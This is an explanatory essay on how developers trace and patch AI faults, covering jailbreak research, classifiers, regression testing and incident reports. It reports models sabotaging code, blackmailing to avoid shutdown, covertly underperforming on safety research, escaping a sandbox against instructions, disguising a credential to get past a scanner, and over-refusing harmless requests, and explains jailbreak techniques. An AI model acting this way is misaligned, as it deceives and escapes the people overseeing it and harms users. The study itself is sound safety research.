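Trends during training can count against an explanation even without retraining. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in flawed tasks with no proper solution. In the most affected group of tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. If training had been rewarding the excuse, the rate should have risen. But the trend can't rule out that the tasks sustained a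 habit that would otherwise have disappeared.

### Retraining with one ingredient changed

Training two models that differ in only one ingredient is the closest thing to testing whether a failure would have happened without that ingredient. The clearest example is the November 2025 work on reward hacking by researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the study's own code.

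The researchers then changed the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't appear. Both models had earned rewards for cheating, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference. The wider misbehaviour also depended on a prompt that left cheating as something the model wasn't supposed to do. It would be true to say that reward hacking caused the first model's misalignment, but an engineer could largely prevent that misalignment without stopping the hacking.

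Other factors may also matter. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers used reinforcement learning alone to train Kimi and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to cheat. The models cheated reliably, and to some extent on unfamiliar tasks, but the researchers saw "basically no misalignment beyond reward hacking". One possible reason is that the researchers hadn't first given the models documents about cheating. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the documents made the difference.

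Anthropic's incident report describes a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion that the company built to test its models. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating contributed to the real attack, though the evidence comes from another company's model and much easier exploits.

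Anthropic also used retraining to investigate Mythos 5. Before release, it had trained one version with some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable. After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these exercises. They scored the released and retrained models for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model averaged about 4.1 and the retrained model about 2.8.

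This is good evidence that the exercises reduce the fault. It doesn't quite test Anthropic's decision to leave them out before release, because the new set was larger than the omitted one, and the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic allows for this. It calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that "likely did contribute" and says it found no single root cause.

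### Where did Claude's blackmail come from?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as in programming. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

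They favour the third explanation and tested it in several ways. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the blackmail test gave the model an email account to use. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the same safety exercises, behaviour on such tests improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as expected if safety training had tied good behaviour mainly to the Claude character.

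Training models on a large set of invented documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that such text can change the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples could counteract a tendency from any source.

The case against the two rival explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, whereas a faulty reward should have made it worse. But in the experiment they describe, the reinforcement learning used a smaller model and only exercises aimed at harmlessness. Because it included no programming tasks, it can't show whether those tasks were to blame.

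Anthropic publicly claimed more than this evidence supports. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, an Ars Technica article, the company attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post says the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories, but gives the gap in safety training as the main cause. Both can be true if the stories gave rise to the behaviour and the gap left it uncorrected. A direct test would compare models pretrained with and without such text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) investigates the effect of pretraining text about AI and concludes that it can be self-fulfilling. This makes it more plausible that the stories influenced Claude 4, but can't establish how much they contributed.

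### A measured fault with no known cause

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, does not establish why GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some of this research. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research on making AI more capable in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, without saying that it was doing worse work.

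Because the tasks matched, this is good evidence that the description caused the gap. It reduced the number of items the model completed by more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so not every model OpenAI trains has this fault. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The evidence about motive is less direct. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which in some cases involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. But the association doesn't show whether the doubts lowered the quality of the work or something else caused both.

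OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but that stage includes many tasks and rewards, and the company says it did not find the exact cause. An experiment like the one on Mythos 5 could narrow down the cause. OpenAI would return to a copy of the model from before the gap grew and continue its training several times, leaving out a different group of tasks each time. Without such a result, OpenAI can measure the gap in its next model but can't tell which part of the training to change.

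## Does a patch repair the weakness or only the reported example?

Users of early chatbots found that role play could get a model to answer requests it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 against this, and the patch worked. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found in *Jailbroken* (2023) that Claude refused all 32 of their harmful test requests when presented as role play, even with a prompt that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. It also refused a harmless request presented that way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the researchers' 28 methods still got Claude to comply.

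The patch closed one route to the failure and left others open. To close the routes that nobody has reported yet, a developer needs to know what they have in common, and researchers disagree about that.

### What jailbreaks may have in common

Wei and colleagues propose two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing an unlikely sentence. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training never included, and answer it.

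The researchers tested the idea of competing objectives by writing two prompts meant to create such a conflict, then changing the wording that created it. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one prompt and from 25% to 0% for the other. For mismatched generalisation, they compared models of different ability. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in an unusual format that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read. The evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models. But it suggests that a more capable model can have weaknesses its predecessor lacked.

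The explanations call for different repairs. If safety training covers too little, developers should extend it to more languages, formats and kinds of task. They should also make their safeguards as capable as the model, because a filter can't block a request it can't interpret. If the training goals conflict, more examples will help less, since training still rewards both goals. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers might then have to build human values into pretraining.

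That last proposal is expensive to test because it requires pretraining a model again. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) presents a version that adds safety reflection during pretraining, but still calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge. Developers have tried both broader training and more capable filters, which are easier to test.

### Safety training that stops after the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model learns to begin with "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows because that is how such sentences usually continue. If something makes the reply begin differently, little stops the model from complying with the request.

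They first showed how much the opening of a reply affects the rest of it. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests before any safety training. When the researchers began its replies with a suitable refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, without any change to the weights. They then compared the model with its safety-trained version, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens. This makes sense because the example refusals people write for training refuse from the start, rather than partway through a dangerous answer.

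If the explanation is right, a model should become safer when it learns to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama further training to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time after the reply had already begun with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often four kinds of attack succeeded on the same set of harmful requests.

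| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompt optimised by computer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The forced openings closely resemble the training examples, so the last two rows are the better test of whether the patch works beyond those examples. It does, but the optimised prompts still worked half as often as before. Either the training didn't go deep enough or those prompts also exploit something else.

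A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. Training the model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers strongly limited how far this training could change the first five tokens of its answers, the rate rose only to 4.6%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could use such a limit, but anyone who has the weights can train without it.

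A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), extends the repair with a training method that suppresses harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. The method also makes forced openings less effective. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful reply goes on, so the model may have the information it needs to stop but not have learned to act on it.

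These results don't rule out competing objectives. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the shallow training to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this tendency causes weaknesses beyond the opening words. Wei and colleagues had described much the same tendency. They and Qi and colleagues may be describing the same conflict, with Qi and colleagues adding where in the reply it is usually decided.

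*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) instead attributes the weakness to refusals that rest on surface patterns rather than reasoning. When the researchers switched off neurons critical for reasoning, the model reasoned much worse but refused about as well as before. They then trained models to explain their refusals step by step, which improved safety more than standard fine-tuning did. But an explained refusal also puts safety-related text well past the first few tokens, so Qi and colleagues' account might predict the same improvement.

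### From one reported jailbreak to a thousand variants

A developer who has just learned of a jailbreak can't wait for researchers to settle this question. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a quick patch blocks attacks beyond the reported example. They took six known jailbreaking strategies and gave each defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy, which the researchers used to train a filter on the defended model's input.

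Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15, or about 94%. The second figure is more useful for judging a patch.

Much of the filter's protection came from the invented variants. When the researchers trained it only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded across the old and altered versions together, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants. Another defence, which searched for patterns of characters in the prompt, did well on the reported strategies but lost much more of its advantage on the altered ones, as one would expect of a patch that depends on wording.

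The researchers chose the alterations themselves, and each was still a version of one of the six strategies. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works might find ways around it, and note that outsiders had broken many other defences within hours of release. Quick patching also assumes that the developer notices the jailbreak and can tolerate a few failures first, which isn't true if one answer could do great harm. A patch can easily look complete. The one in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reduced the success rate to 0% for three kinds of attack, but all three were already known.

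### Filters for whole classes of request

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are built around the subject of a request rather than a reported trick. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for what a filter should allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what it should block, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. They used a language model to turn the rules into thousands of examples, which they then translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreaks. This is close to the repair needed for mismatched generalisation, because the filter learns to recognise one subject in many forms.

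Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% on automated tests about chemical weapons, which included new jailbreak attempts. They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

People had tested an earlier, stricter version for more than 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most questions on a subject, and none of the testers found one. One report looked like a success at first, but a software error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed that error.

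The first generation of classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and further testing found attacks in which each looked harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that checks the answer together with the question. To save money, a cheap filter selects which conversations go to a larger classifier. In the final system, this filter is a probe of the protected model's activations. This partly meets Wei and colleagues' demand that safeguards be as capable as the model, since the probe can use any information the model has computed about the text.

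| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that compares it with the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues used a first-generation system that flagged 0.073% of requests as their baseline, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

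Who tests a system matters, even when testers are paid for finding weaknesses. None of the paid testers in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The patch that brought Fable 5 back

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier, and access returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

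According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of the technique, so its 99% is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result for strategies the filter had seen, not their result for altered ones.

Anthropic had reasons to regard this as enough. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. It also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small breach of this "safety margin" exposes nothing dangerous. The company says it is probably impossible to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it aims to keep them narrow, hard to find and quick to fix.

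Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives a higher score to those that work on many different targets or tasks. The breadth of a patch matters for the same reason, but the scale has no score for it.

A very broad patch can restrict harmless requests along with dangerous ones, as Fable 5's biology safeguards did. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. This protected against jailbreaks nobody had thought of, but it also gave people asking about their blood tests the less capable model. In August the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced these transfers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous research, but didn't publish how often the classifier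 missed dangerous requests before and after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better detection of harmful requests rather than greater leniency.

### OpenAI's repair of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when staff began using a model that could work for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model misbehaved on its own while working on ordinary tasks, which gave OpenAI a repair problem similar to that of jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks need a person who wants the harmful answer.

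In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, their workplace chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

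In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it, so it disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and openly stated that purpose.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together.

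OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving rates, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It also notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model does not misbehave in a replay, the patch may have worked, or the model may have happened to do something else.

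The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. If that is why the reviewers rated the miss low, they were judging the action by its result, as the students in the surgery experiment did.

OpenAI restored limited access and says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is useful evidence from real work, which a replay can't provide, but OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it covers or how often they involved a similar conflict.

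### Forty-seven tests for one rule and none for another

An engineer who had spent decades verifying chips and self-driving cars objected that OpenAI's replay is limited to known incidents. The replayed runs vary, but all start from situations that have already gone wrong. OpenAI had run into this limit earlier that month, when agents got around a package server it had repaired.

The engineer also asked which rule the model had broken. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, centers on a "chain of command" that decides whose instructions apply when they conflict. A direct order to post only to Slack should outrank a contest's general instructions. The spec also covers the harder part of this case, which is that a user who assigns a task may implicitly give some authority to the material that comes with it. OpenAI's incident report doesn't mention the spec or either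 of these issues.

The engineer counted the prompts in OpenAI's public test set for the spec and found 47 for the general chain-of-command rule, but none for the clauses on implicitly delegated authority, controlling side effects, or asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI describes the set as 596 prompts on 225 points, covering every section of the spec, mostly with simple everyday situations. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a section can have many tests while one of its clauses has none.

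OpenAI says it tests agents' behaviour internally, so a gap in the public set doesn't prove that the company never tested the clause. But its report says its existing evaluations had not captured these failures, so the internal tests missed them too.

Filling such gaps needn't take much human labour. *SpecEval* (2025) uses a language model to write test prompts for every statement in a developer's published specification. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should also report how closely their models follow their specifications. Such reports could show outsiders whether a repair had made the model follow the rule better in general or only in the reported case.

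### What a better test would include

The engineer proposed mapping the conditions under which the failure could occur. For the contest incident, the map might record where the conflicting instruction came from (another user, the task's documents or an unknown web page), whether the action can be undone, and whether the conflict arises early, midway or late in the run. That gives 18 combinations (3 × 2 × 3), and the incident is one of them. Testers would generate cases for all 18 and report the results for each combination separately, so that a good average can't hide a bad result.

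Some of these cases should be held out from the patch's design and training. OpenAI found that improving on tests built from its incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But once a team trains against a test, a better score may only show that the model has learned that test. Peng and colleagues' altered strategies are a modest example of held-out variants.

The team should also write down what it expects before running the tests, because afterward it could fit either of the two most likely explanations of the contest incident to the results. The model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack after hours of work. If so, failures should be rare early in a run and should fall sharply if someone repeats the instruction shortly before the model posts its results. Alternatively, the model may have remembered the instruction but given the contest's rules priority. In that case, failures should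 be about as common early as late, and training the model's memory should help little.

OpenAI says the most useful evaluation reports state what claim a test was designed to check and what evidence shows the result is valid. Its own replay report states the claim better than it states the evidence for the result's validity.

Test results may be invalid if the model recognises the test. Claude Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulations, and a model could also behave well because it has noticed that a situation is staged. Replays are especially easy to recognise because the reconstructed environment may contain old dates or services that don't respond. Testers can search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, though finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice. They can also run the same cases with more and less realistic details. If the model misbehaves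 more often as the details become more convincing, the original test understated the problem.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a company does all this, runs 300 trials of its patched model and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

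(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a patched model still fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result less likely, so statisticians take 1% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

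A rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. Claude v1.3 resisted a role-play prompt in all 32 requests tested, but by the same calculation its failure rate could still be up to about 9%.

The limits are looser when the results are broken down by combination of conditions. If the company spreads its 300 trials evenly over the 18 combinations on the map, each gets about 17, and even if a combination shows no failures, its failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. Running all 300 trials on the original incident would give a tighter limit, but only for that incident. The company has to decide which conditions matter most and give those the most trials.

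The calculation also helps with results that are nearly perfect. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' final system. With one weakness found, the upper limit is about 4.7, instead of 3, divided by the number of attempts, or one in 42,000. The measured rate for the first generation was one in 53,000, so this count alone doesn't show that the final system is stronger. The calculation is only rough here because the attempts weren't independent, since testers learn from each failed attempt and build on whatever nearly worked.

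Attackers can try repeatedly and choose where to try. If 1% of attempts with a known technique got past a filter, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A low average failure rate is reassuring for accidental faults, such as a forgotten instruction. Against an attacker, a developer also needs to know how much work it takes to find the remaining failures and how much harm one could do.

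## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned to remove one fault?

Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request presented as role play, apparently as a side effect of the training that made it resist role-play jailbreaks. In engineering, a *regression* is something that worked before a change and fails after it. A developer who tests only the repaired fault won't notice regressions, and users may discover them weeks later in work unrelated to the original incident.

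### Why a small training change spreads

A language model uses the same weights for everything, whereas a conventional program usually has separate code for separate jobs. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights in whatever way makes the example answers more likely. Many adjustments would do this, and the developer had only one of them in mind.

Suppose a simple model refuses any request that scores above 1. The score starts at 0, and the model adds one weight if the request contains the word "kill" and another if the user wants to hurt somebody. Both weights are initially 0. Engineers train the model to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?", which has both features, so training raises both weights equally, say to 0.6. The request now scores 1.2 and the model refuses it. "How do I kill a frozen program?" has only the first feature and now scores 0.6, so the model still answers.

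But training keeps rewarding higher scores after the model starts to refuse. If the engineers continue until both weights reach 1.1, the model will also refuse the question about the frozen program. Nothing in the training discouraged this, though one example of a good answer to that question would have done so.

Real models have billions of weights, but similar reasoning applies. To a first approximation, a small training step on an example *x* changes the model's output on another prompt *x′* by

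step size × K(*x′*, *x*) × error on *x*

where K measures how far the same changes in the weights would move both outputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses K to explain why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. K is high between one harmful request and another, which is how a model learns to refuse harmful requests that weren't in its training. It can also be high between a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it, so the refusals spread there as well.

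*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activation shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on test prompts, as one would expect if training had made one general change instead of many specific ones.

### Counting what an update breaks

Average accuracy can hide regressions because improvements elsewhere cancel them out. Researchers therefore count *negative flips*, the cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is usually the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases.

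Suppose a company gives a model the same 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but 5% of the answers change from right to wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 70 answers and broke 50. A customer who relied on the old model's correct answers will find that one in 16 is now wrong. The two accuracy figures don't show this, because they would be the same if the update had fixed 20 answers and broken none, or fixed 200 and broken 180. Some researchers divide the number of broken answers by the number the old model got right instead of by all cases, which gives 6.25% here, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

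*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Apple, fine-tuned successive versions of small open models for the same tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a multiple-choice test called HellaSwag barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong. About as many must have gone from wrong to right, so roughly one answer in five changed. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, accuracy rose by 8 points and only 3.09% of answers went from right to wrong. These were new base models, and a patch changes much less, but the Llama result shows that accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change.

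Because models answer partly at random, some changes in their answers between versions are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) accounted for this by asking each version 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Cacioli reports that answers reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%, but these figures are approximate because the paper's counts for Llama don't all agree. The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and improved in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law and improved in the other three. Comparing only one answer per question from each Llama version would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise.

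It is hard to predict which correct answers will become wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to open models, all of which raised average accuracy. In one, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new model chose the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, correct answers were more likely to become wrong where the old model's confidence had been low. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old model's confidence predicted these changes barely better than chance. No other signal they tried worked best for every task and update. A team that rechecks only the cases where its old model had low confidence will therefore miss many regressions.

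### When harmless training weakens refusals

Most research on the side effects of fine-tuning covers models that customers have adapted to their own tasks or that researchers have deliberately taught to behave badly, rather than models trained to correct a fault. These studies show how widely a small change can affect a model's behaviour, but not how often a patch does harm.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised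 it from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have undone some of the model's safety training, or that training it to be helpful may have worked against its tendency to refuse. Both are plausible, since nearly every example in such a dataset rewards answering. A patch that teaches a model to stop refusing medical questions could presumably have the same effect, because nearly all of its training examples would also reward answering.

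Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so a developer who retested only requests about violence, for example, could underestimate the damage.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and OpenAI later linked it to a "misaligned persona" feature. Models trained on secure code didn't show it. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code didn't show it either when users had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so the code alone can't explain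 the effect.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that its researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. Those two were among the largest, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models.

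*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment across eight open models and 13 training datasets. Deception increased fairly consistently, but the other changes varied, and a model with a low overall rate of misalignment could still have changed greatly in one behaviour. All the models also became less coherent, which a check for malice alone would have missed.

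Even an apparent recovery can mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

Some side effects may come from associations that a model learned long before the patch. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such associations by training two open models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed almost no sign of either habit. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples of Ducky's style of explaining science, the models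 also began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

Across three characters and both models, the untrained habit appeared in 23 to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. It never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents. It also depended on training the particular habit that the documents had paired with it, since fine-tuning one of the models on similar habits, such as explaining science like a teacher, brought it out at most 10% of the time.

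Before the fine-tuning, even questions designed to reveal the second habit didn't bring it out. But when Hahm and colleagues used a system prompt to make a model trained only on the documents show the first habit, the second appeared in roughly half of its answers. Testers could therefore have found the link in advance, but only if they had asked for the first habit while checking for the second. The result also means that a system prompt patch could have the same side effect as fine-tuning. However, Hahm and colleagues planted the links with documents written for the purpose, so their results don't show how common such links are in ordinary training text.

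### Edits that accumulate

Even model editing, seemingly the most precise repair available, can ruin a model after many edits, though one edit may do little harm. It changes selected weights to replace a stored fact. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports the effects of a series of medical edits on a model with 8 billion weights. After 50 edits with MEMIT, an older method, the model's score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 77.9 to 0. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to leave other stored knowledge alone, the score was still 76.5.

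AlphaEdit also substantially damaged mathematics and language skills when researchers used it to edit thousands of facts at once in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025). *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes such damage to noise, meaning the small unintended changes that come with each edit and add up. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), successive edits to models that write code damaged their performance on unrelated programming tasks.

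A developer who makes one edit after each incident should compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous version, because fifty losses that are each too small to notice could add up to a large one.

### What corrective changes break

Few studies apply a correction to a model and then measure what else it damaged. The best-documented side effect is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, safety training made two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but it also raised their refusal rate for harmless prompts with alarming wording to more than 20%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that stock refusals in the training examples contribute to over-refusal because the model learns to associate them with superficial features of harmful requests.

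Refusal rates in recent benchmarks vary widely with the prompts used. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses prompts about biological research, and three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so caution about risk can't be the whole explanation. Refusals are much rarer in everyday use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from real conversations, and some of those refusals may have been appropriate.

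Some refusals come from a filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model to be less cautious could remove at most about a quarter of those refusals.

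Benchmarks like these compare finished products, so they can't show which patch caused a refusal. Comparisons between releases have the same limitation. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that text-only attacks became slightly less successful between two generations of GPT models, while multimodal attacks became 18% more successful. Any of the many differences between the generations could have caused these changes.

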